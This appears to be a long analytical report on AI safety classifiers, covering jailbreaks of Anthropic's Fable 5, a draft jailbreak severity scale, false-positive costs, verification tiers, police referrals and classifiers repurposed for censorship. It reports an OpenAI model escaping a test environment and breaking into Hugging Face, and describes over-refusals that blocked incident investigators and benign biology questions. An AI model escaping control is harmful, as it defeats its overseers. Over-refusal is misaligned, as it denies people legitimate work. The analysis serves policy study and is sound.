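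On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The timing does not show whether the new classifier or the tests on weaker models did more to persuade officials.

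Outside critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's stronger model and stressed how quickly people had bypassed its restrictions. CNAS thought jailbreaks were unavoidable and was more concerned that the government had no procedure for responding to them. It recommended that officials reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity before choosing a response. If the government had done this in June, it might have learned within days what Anthropic later reported.

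Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it brought the model back.

According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which CNAS cites, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

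### The proposed severity scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, by a security practitioner, describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how long an attacker will take to find a prompt that gets through or how much damage it will do, so companies and governments need a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent.

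In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
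| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scorer adds the four ratings to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise the level if the sum seems too low for the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

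In one of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of software. The flaw has been public since December 2021 and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0 regardless of the other axes, even if it is public and works on the first try.

If the same jailbreak had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, its capability gain would have been high. It would still have scored 0 for breadth if it worked only on that flaw, but the draft lists a novel, critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example rated CJS-4, the top of the scale, in which a public prompt disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive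 tasks.

Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything the jailbreak in Amazon's report unlocked, so the jailbreak would probably score CJS-0. But nobody could have established that score on June 12 without first running the same tasks on the weaker models. The scale would have given officials a list of things to test, but they would still have had to decide what to do before the results came in.

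### What the scale leaves to judgment

The most important judgment is which existing tools to compare the jailbroken model with. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process, so it matters a lot whether a scorer gives 0 or 1 to a model that does in a minute what a scanner does in an hour. If several companies' models eventually become able to plan a serious attack, a jailbreak of any one of them could score zero because the others offer the same help. Each company would then have little reason to fix its own model, even though attackers would be better off than before.

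A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but its score rises to the maximum as soon as someone posts it. Each score therefore needs a date, and a company that postpones a fix because of a low score is relying on nobody else finding the technique.

Adding the ratings is also a choice, and it makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by about the same amount. The draft's steeply rising levels suggest this, but nobody has shown that a point of breadth increases the danger as much as a point of discoverability.

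CNAS proposed a different set of axes a few days before Anthropic's draft. Both sets cover how broadly a jailbreak works, what it unlocks and how many people can obtain it, but only CNAS has a separate axis for depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Depth would have mattered for the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, which became more useful to an attacker when the institute extended it from single replies to longer tasks.

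Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can control a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The scale rates the technique, so each operator has to assess its own exposure. Most probably won't, judging by how organisations have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's scale. Many used CVSS scores alone to decide what to fix first, and Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than picking flaws at random.

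Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. The article favours an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI. Its author is a founding member of that project, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendation but does not answer the objection.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since taken up the idea. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it proposed a CVSS-style system in November 2026 for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum represents several AI developers, so its scale may be more consistent across companies than one from Anthropic alone, but those developers also make the models whose jailbreaks it would grade.

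## What to do when the filter flags something

A flag means only that a score has passed a threshold. The operator still has to decide how to respond, and the options range from adding a line of text to the answer to calling the police. False alarms do more harm when the response is harsher, so the operator needs a higher threshold for refusing a question than for adding a helpline number to the answer.

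| Response | What a false alarm does to a harmless user | False positive rate an operator might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Adds a line to read | 5% of questions |
| Ask for context | Costs one more message | 3% |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Gives a poorer answer | 1% |
| Refuse | Gives no answer | 0.1% |
| Send to human review | Lets a stranger read the chat | 1%, if there are enough reviewers |
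| Suspend the account | Cuts off the service | 1 in 100,000 users, after human review |
| Report to the authorities | May bring police to the door | 1 in a million users, after human review |

These rates are rough judgements. The figures for refusal and review match the ones Anthropic uses for its blocking classifiers and for self-assessment.

Asking for context suits the unexplained question about paracetamol. A poisoner can lie in reply, but a worried parent loses only a few seconds.

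Falling back to a weaker model works when the danger depends on how capable the model is. A weaker model can still explain proteins to a student while giving less help to someone designing a virus. The fallback would do little for the hospital, because even a weak model can copy a lethal dose from a leaflet.

Staff time limits human review. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the hospital's classifier would flag 1,089 questions a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take 36 hours, the work of about five full-time pharmacists. With a 0.1% false positive rate, it would flag 190, which one pharmacist could read.

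Operators usually suspend accounts for a pattern of behaviour. Anthropic "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak its models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. But a rule that suspends anyone after three flags can catch innocent users. If a patient asks 200 harmless questions a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 900. For a nurse on a poisons ward who asks as many harmless questions but sets off the filter 2% of the time, the chance is 76%. A person should therefore read the flagged questions before anyone loses an account.

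### Wrongful blocks on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with such broad classifiers partly because flagged requests fell back to another model instead of being refused. In June 2026 that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. Fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. If fallbacks had been spread evenly, someone with three sessions a day would have had at most about one a week.

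The flags were not spread evenly, because the classifiers covered almost all of biology. On the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time the article appeared. Users at least saw a notice that they were getting a weaker model. Anthropic had planned to hide separate limits on AI development work but dropped that plan after a backlash.

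Anthropic has described the effect of its August 2026 biology update in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks fell by 85%. In September, it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September claim is narrower, so a researcher whose work involves viruses should not expect 85% fewer fallbacks.

After the export controls of June 2026, Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Version 5.1, released in September, reduced interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by about 60%. Part of the drop occurred because Anthropic began allowing the model to look for software flaws, so the full reduction can't be attributed to a more accurate classifier.

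Anthropic also reported 60% fewer false positives. The two figures are consistent if nearly all the earlier interventions were mistakes. If 30 of every 100 had been correct and the new version still made them, removing 60% of the 70 mistakes would have cut the total by only 42%. The figures could also be consistent if the new version made fewer correct interventions. The announcement doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is true.

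Even after the change, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The difference is a rough estimate of how much the stricter safeguards lower performance.

The current version dates from November 9, 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic still separates a public model with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards from a less restricted one for approved organisations.

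Another complaint came ten days later, in techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The blogger, an engineer, had asked Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's published bands class fixing a known flaw as benign, so this block was probably an error. The engineer also objects that Claude would not help him test whether published attack code could work against his service. That block was probably intentional, because an attacker could use the same code.

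According to Kelly in *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI warns that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra can interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. When the monitor pauses a task on OpenAI's API, the task ends. An agent may by then have changed only half the files it needed to, so wrongly blocking a task midway can be worse than refusing it at the start.

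### The refused investigation at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with its usual cloud model, but that model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an openly available model with fewer restrictions, delayed the company's response. *The safety penalty*, a post from Cisco's security research group, Talos, uses the case to argue that safeguards meant for the public slow down defenders.

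Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, reports that Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work of investigating an incident because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack almost the same as carrying one out. This would be hard to avoid in a classifier that reads only text, since an investigator has to paste in the attacker's code.

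Talos complains that attackers can choose an open model that doesn't refuse, so refusals don't hinder them, and that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. These points weaken each other somewhat. If open models are nearly as good, defenders lose little by using them, but if they are clearly worse, blocking the best models does deny attackers something valuable. The remaining problem is the time defenders need to switch models during an attack. Hugging Face could switch because hosting models is its business, but most hospitals could not.

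One reason Anthropic gives is that Fable 5's hacking ability is valuable to criminals, so they have a motive to spend money getting past the safeguards. In biology, where the attackers could be states, it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. It also says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

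This is a good argument for blocking abilities that only the strongest models have, but a weak one for refusing to read the records of a past break-in, since GLM-5.2 was able to read them. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their model refuses and set up a second model that they control. Teams could test both models on records from an old incident before a new one happens.

### What verified users must prove

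Verification is the developers' main answer to these complaints. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers:

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | What they must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie; company details for organisations; a description of the work | Two days |
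| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and proof of expertise, such as an accreditation | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test those systems | None |

Verified users get Claude Mythos and other models with fewer blocks, though Anthropic warns that some allowed work will still trigger the classifiers. Extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference remain prohibited in every tier. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier.

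The programme also covers work that should not need it. Anthropic classes malware analysis as benign, but in an October version of the programme's page, where it explains who should apply, it says the classifiers may interrupt this work. Analysts whose work is interrupted then have to submit a passport to get around the classifier's mistake.

Delay was a stronger objection in October, when the target for a decision was seven business days. A two-day wait is tolerable for planned work, but it would not have helped Hugging Face in the middle of a break-in. Teams that may need access have to apply in advance, which favours those that already know about the programme.

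The privacy objection concerns both the ID and the chats. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* describes users' fears that someone might store their documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that a contractor, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that its contract limits how it can use them. A breach at Persona would still expose both. As for the chats, the engineer behind techtipsy complained that joining means giving up any exemption from data retention. That is wrong for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, because Anthropic's current rules let them keep it for internal work. Everyone else has to let Anthropic store the data, which is a real drawback for someone working on unreleased software.

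Access is also unequal. Independent researchers cannot get beyond the lowest tier, however skilled they are. To qualify, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. According to the October page, Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organisation works in and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. Biologists face a similar problem at OpenAI, which limits its programme to select institutions even though it concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

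Some inequality is unavoidable, since the programme works by trusting some people more than others. It is easiest to justify in the upper tiers, where a mistake could put a power grid at risk. In the lowest tier, better classifiers would help more people than faster checks would.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In 2025, Anthropic said that it manually vetted users it exempted from its classifiers. A much larger group used its models without the biology classifiers and without that vetting. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that these classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, to April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced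 about 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, but many could not have screened out even a less capable person seeking a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have been hired.

Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming. That is reassuring, but Sonnet 5 may have missed some high-risk transcripts, and the review came too late to block any answers.

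Accuracy tests could not have revealed the gap, because they measure a classifier only on the text it receives. A filter's real recall is its measured recall multiplied by the share of harmful traffic it covers. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful questions it receives, but receives only 90% of them, catches 85.5% overall. Recall falls further if attackers find the uncovered route, because they will all use it.

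The missing logs made the gap harder to notice, because a switched-off filter produces the same empty queue as a day with no harmful questions. A simple way for the hospital to guard against this is to compare the number of scores in the log with the number of questions asked. If patients ask 70,000 questions on the website and 30,000 in the phone app, the log should contain 100,000 scores. Every morning, a technician can also send a known harmful question through each route, including staff accounts and test servers, and check that a flag arrives.

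### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

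On February 10, 2026, about eight months after the ban, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The 18-year-old attacker killed eight people, wounded about 25 others and then killed herself, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The news of the ban came from a Wall Street Journal report, which OpenAI confirmed, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Police said that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack. The company had considered alerting them in 2025 but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for referral, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

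The classifier did flag the attacker, so a more accurate one would have changed nothing. What mattered was the decision made after the flag. The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name was public.

The Logic reported that Canada's government had threatened legislation. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. It had loosened its criteria some months before the letter, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI considers a referral. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

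Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Police would have had eight months, but they might have found no crime to act on.

### Whether to report more people

A case from Florida supports a lower bar. In spring 2026 a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. He had also been sending the woman threats from temporary phone numbers. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

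He had told ChatGPT that he owned several guns, but *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that his lawyer later said he owned none. The chats were an unreliable guide to what he could do, but messages on the woman's phone confirmed that the threat was real. Police could find those messages but OpenAI could not, which is a good reason to refer some cases before the company is sure.

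One argument against lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police is that it can add far more false reports than correct ones. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence. With a high threshold, it reports 400 of them and wrongly reports one in a million of the other users, or 500 people. With a lower threshold, it reports 450 of them and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the others, or 5,000 people. The lower threshold catches 50 more dangerous people but sends the police after 4,500 more harmless ones, or 90 for each additional dangerous person. That may be acceptable if the police make a phone call, but not if they break down a door.

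A lower bar could also stop people from talking. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) argues that users who fear surveillance will censor themselves, which would hide the people who most need help. It draws a comparison with the Tarasoff case, in which California's highest court held that therapists may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions. Huxiu also notes that US law lets companies disclose users' data in an emergency but sets no standard for when they should, so each company writes its own.

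OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Regular reports are due from early 2027. To show whether the threshold for referral is right, they would need to include how many accounts people reviewed, how many referrals the police found credible and how many users attacked someone after a decision not to refer them, as well as the number of referrals.

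Dropping the requirement for a target, means and timing seems right, because few people would type all three into a chat. Loosening the criteria much further would be hard to justify until those figures exist. OpenAI is also adding responses that don't involve the police, which makes false alarms much easier to undo. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats show signs of violence, and OpenAI plans to let it end conversations with someone fixated on harming others.

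### Notice and appeal

Users can get a wrongful block corrected only if they know about it. A useful notice includes the rule, the flagged message, whether a person or a program made the decision, and how to object. It can leave out the score and threshold, which would mostly help someone trying to get past the filter. An appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the first decision and can reverse it. Successful appeals also give the operator labelled examples of false alarms, though only from users who chose to appeal.

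Appeals are easiest when someone can check the disputed fact. If Anthropic closes an account because it suspects the user is under 18, it emails them a link to an outside age check and restores the account if they pass, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. No similar test exists for a novelist who loses an account over a murder scene, so a person has to read the chats.

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of this compulsory for hosting services, which store information at their users' request. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes a user's content or closes an account for breaking the law or the service's terms must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term involved, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 18 requires hosting services to tell the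 authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

Lawmakers wrote the act with websites and social networks in mind, so parts of it are hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot service that saves users' conversations and files arguably hosts them. If so, it would have to provide a statement of reasons when it closes an account because of what someone typed. Refusing a single request probably would not require one, because the service doesn't remove the user's question, and the answer it withholds isn't something the user provided. It is less clear whether a fallback counts as a partial suspension of the service.

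The act's stronger right of appeal applies only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and most small companies are exempt. A platform must accept complaints for at least six months and cannot leave decisions on them to software alone. These rules cover a social network with a built-in chatbot when it removes a public post, but not a chatbot used only for private conversations.

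If the hospital's assistant stores no conversations, it is probably not a hosting service either. A patient who is wrongly refused still needs an answer that day, so the refusal should give the pharmacy's phone number, and the pharmacist who answers should be able to see which rule blocked the question.

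## The same classifiers used for censorship and surveillance

Suppose the hospital's director deletes the policy line that blocks requests for amounts that would injure someone and replaces it with "Flag criticism of the hospital's managers." The classifier applies the new line to the next question, with the same scoring method as before. A nurse who asks the assistant how to report an understaffed ward now gets a high score, and someone who asks how much it would take to poison a person may get a low one.

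| Part of the filter | Looking for harm | Looking for criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Policy line | Block amounts that would injure someone | Flag criticism of the managers |
| Model and scoring formula | Policy-reading guard, one-word verdict | The same |
| Threshold | Chosen on pharmacists' labels | Chosen on the director's labels |
| Response to a flag | Refuse and show the pharmacy's number | Send the text and the user's name to the director |

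Switching a classifier from detecting weapons content to detecting criticism is easiest with a model that takes its policy from the prompt, such as Llama Guard. An encoder or a probe would need new labelled examples, but a language model can generate them from a constitution about criticism just as it can from one about weapons.

A classifier that is accurate on one task is not automatically accurate on another, so a careful censor would have to define what counts as criticism, decide hard cases and label examples, as the pharmacists did for medicines. A censor who doesn't mind false alarms can skip most of that work.

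### What language models add to word lists

The post "Congratulations to the mayor, whose new bridge lasted an entire week" contains no insulting words, so a word list would miss it, but a language model can usually detect that it mocks the mayor. The model can also detect the same complaint in different words or another language, whereas a word list would need an entry for each version.

Language models also cost less than human readers. Censors have always been able to hire people who understand sarcasm, but they could not pay them to read everything. At the cost assumed for the hospital, $15 for 100,000 questions, a language model could read 10 million posts for $1,500. People who spent two minutes on each post would need about 333,000 hours.

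A language model may not recognise a nickname that users invented after its training, just as a keyword list misses one that nobody has added. It also cannot determine what a vague rule means or distinguish a person who mocks the mayor while organising a protest from one who is only complaining.

Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a language model could "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity of state-led information control", according to Global Voices, a citizen media site. There is less evidence about how censors were actually using language models in 2025.

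### The leaked dataset

In early 2025 Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a collection of Chinese articles on an unsecured server. Global Voices puts it at about 133,000 items and 300 gigabytes. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analysed a small part of it and found that each article came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories for monitoring public opinion. The articles date from roughly February to December 2024.

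The categories include culture and sports, but the instruction ranks military information, social developments and current affairs as "highest priority". Social developments covers emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, news that tends to cause public anger. Taiwan's political situation is the only specific example in the 38 descriptions.

China Media Project also pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, which replied with one of the categories in a format that other software can read. DeepSeek's model did the same job. Both are general-purpose chatbots, so this shows that a written policy can be enough to turn an ordinary language model into a monitoring tool.

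The instruction sorts articles by topic, much like the first stage of OpenAI's biology filter. A bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers counted as military information, although it suited the government. For censorship, a person or another program would still have to decide which articles to delete, answer or promote. The categories also overlap. Articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs.

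Nobody has established who built the dataset. The server was linked to Baidu, and China Media Project infers that Baidu is automating work that tens of thousands of people used to do, though it acknowledges that it could not confirm the company as the source. The files' location is weak evidence for that inference, because Baidu rents servers to other companies, any of which could have put the files there. The three priority categories suggest a government client, but many private firms monitor public opinion for Chinese officials. The files could be training data, a trial run or part of a working system, and they don't show that anyone removed any posts.

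### Five Chinese chatbots

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues from the security conference NDSS in February 2026, provides more systematic evidence. Xiao is one of its four authors. With the help of three experts, the team wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Between March 9 and 16, 2025, they put each of the 240 versions to five chatbots, five times per chatbot. They also recorded the traffic between each chatbot and the browser, which showed at what stage a block occurred.

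| Chatbot | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common place for a block |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Answer |
| Kimi | 117 | Answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Answer |
| Qwen | 62 | Question |
| Doubao | 14 | Question |

The filters run at the same points as a safety filter would. All five services could block a question on arrival or stop an answer as the model wrote it. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also stop between the web search and the start of the answer.

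Blocks on questions were very consistent. Qwen blocked 33 questions on arrival, each in all five runs. Blocks on answers varied more. Counting each service separately, 349 questions led to a blocked answer at least once, but only 29 did so every time. Some of this variation may come from the answers rather than the filters, because a chatbot words its answer differently in each run. DeepSeek often blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because a correct answer nearly always contains Xi Jinping's name.

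Ablove and colleagues conclude that the services still relied on "traditional, dated blocking strategies". Differences between languages are better evidence for this than consistent blocking, since a language model can also give the same verdict each time it scores the same question. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked identical sets of questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but largely different ones in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territory on arrival in English but usually answered them in Chinese. Kimi blocked the question about China's leader on arrival in Simplified characters but let it through in Traditional ones. A classifier that judged meaning would probably treat translations more alike, while a word list misses any translation that nobody has added.

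This limits what anyone can conclude from the leaked dataset. In 2024 somebody was preparing to use a language model to sort articles, but in March 2025 five of China's best-known chatbots still appeared to depend on older, list-based filters. The companies behind them had excellent language models of their own, so they didn't lack the ability to use one for filtering. Lists may have been fast and predictable enough to satisfy regulators.

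The study measured only visible blocking, so it left out what the models had learned in training to avoid saying. It also covered chatbots, whereas the dataset concerns the monitoring of published articles. All five services changed between January 2025 and the end of the study, and they may well use different filters now.

### Tools for watching people

A surveillance tool can classify messages the same way a chatbot's filter does, but use the results to find the people who wrote them. OpenAI has described several attempts to build such tools. It discovered these attempts because the people involved asked ChatGPT for help.

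OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that wrote sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool read posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Reddit, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to Chinese authorities. In code that one user wanted to debug, the model most often listed for the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B. Meta built its safety filter Llama Guard 3 from the same model, which anyone could download.

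OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that later in the year another user asked for promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. A third user asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn officials about the movements of "high-risk" Uyghur-related people. The proposal did not define "high-risk", which would leave the police free to decide afterwards whom the term covered.

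OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a request for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send risk warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. The word "harmful" would look ordinary in a safety policy, but it means little until someone defines it.

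Officials can also censor people through someone else's classifier. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that colleagues had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were sent or that they caused the restriction. If they did, a system meant to protect users from abuse silenced someone who was being abused. A more accurate classifier might not have prevented this, because some of the user's other fake reports reportedly included fabricated evidence.

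These reports are good evidence that people wanted such tools, but weaker evidence that the tools worked. OpenAI saw pitches, proposals and code, but could not verify that any Chinese government body had used the finished products. None of the monitoring ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI has a reason to emphasise these cases because it competes with Chinese developers and uses the reports to promote what it calls "democratic AI". However, its caveats are fairly specific, and some of the related online activity was public, so others could check it.

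### Visa holders' posts in the United States

The United States government checks the social media of visa applicants. In a directive of March 25, 2025, the State Department told consular officers to review the accounts of student visa applicants, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. By July 2026 the review applied to most applicants for temporary visas, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. In August the department defended its online screening but would not confirm or deny a reported memo extending it to foreign journalists, according to Prokerala's *US defends wider social media visa checks*.

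How much of this reading is done by software, and what the software looks for, is in dispute. Three unions, representing car workers (the UAW), communications workers and teachers, are suing over what they call a surveillance programme aimed at people already living lawfully in the country. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to search for disfavoured opinions and then acts against people who hold them. The views it says are targeted include "hostile attitudes" towards American culture or institutions, whatever officials consider "hateful ideology", and remarks that make light of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

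The complaint traces the programme to "Catch and Revoke", a State Department effort, begun in March 2025, to cancel the visas of students it accused of supporting Hamas. It also describes a "Tiger Team" of Department of Homeland Security analysts who compiled records on particular speakers. Some of the background is undisputed. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a $30 million award in April 2025 to the software company Palantir for ImmigrationOS, an immigration enforcement platform, but the award alone does not show that the platform classifies anyone's opinions.

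Federal judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case on October 1, 2026, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. At this stage, a court asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. The ruling lets the unions seek evidence about the software, but it doesn't establish that the software works as they say.

The unions also allege harm to people whom no classifier has flagged. They say members have deleted accounts, avoided protests and withdrawn from union posts, and some citizens have stopped posting to protect foreign relatives. If so, the programme can suppress speech even when it is inaccurate or not in use, as long as people believe it monitors what they write.

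### Ten million people and a 1% error rate

If a government screens 10 million people using a classifier with a 1% false positive rate, it wrongly flags about 100,000 of them. If 1,000 of the 10 million are planning violence and the classifier catches 900, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Officers would need about 17,000 hours to spend ten minutes on each flagged person, and a hurried officer may treat the flag itself as evidence.

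In August 2025, the State Department said it was reviewing more than 55 million visa holders for possible violations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge rules State Department can't deny visas using Trump travel ban* (2025). The review covers much more than speech, and the department did not say it used a classifier. But a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 550,000 people in a group that size.

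A low error rate per post can also become a high one per person. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts and reads 100 posts by each of the 10 million people. If the errors were independent, about 950,000 people (9.5%) would be wrongly flagged at least once. Errors usually cluster, so the true number would be lower, but the false flags would be concentrated among people who write in a dialect, joke a lot or discuss politics for a living.

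The hospital has a reason to fix such errors because it is trying to help the patients who are wrongly refused. An agency may weigh its errors differently, and the people it wrongly flags have no say in the weighting. If its officials think that missing one dangerous person is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, then under the threshold rule they should flag anyone whose probability of being dangerous is above about 0.1%.

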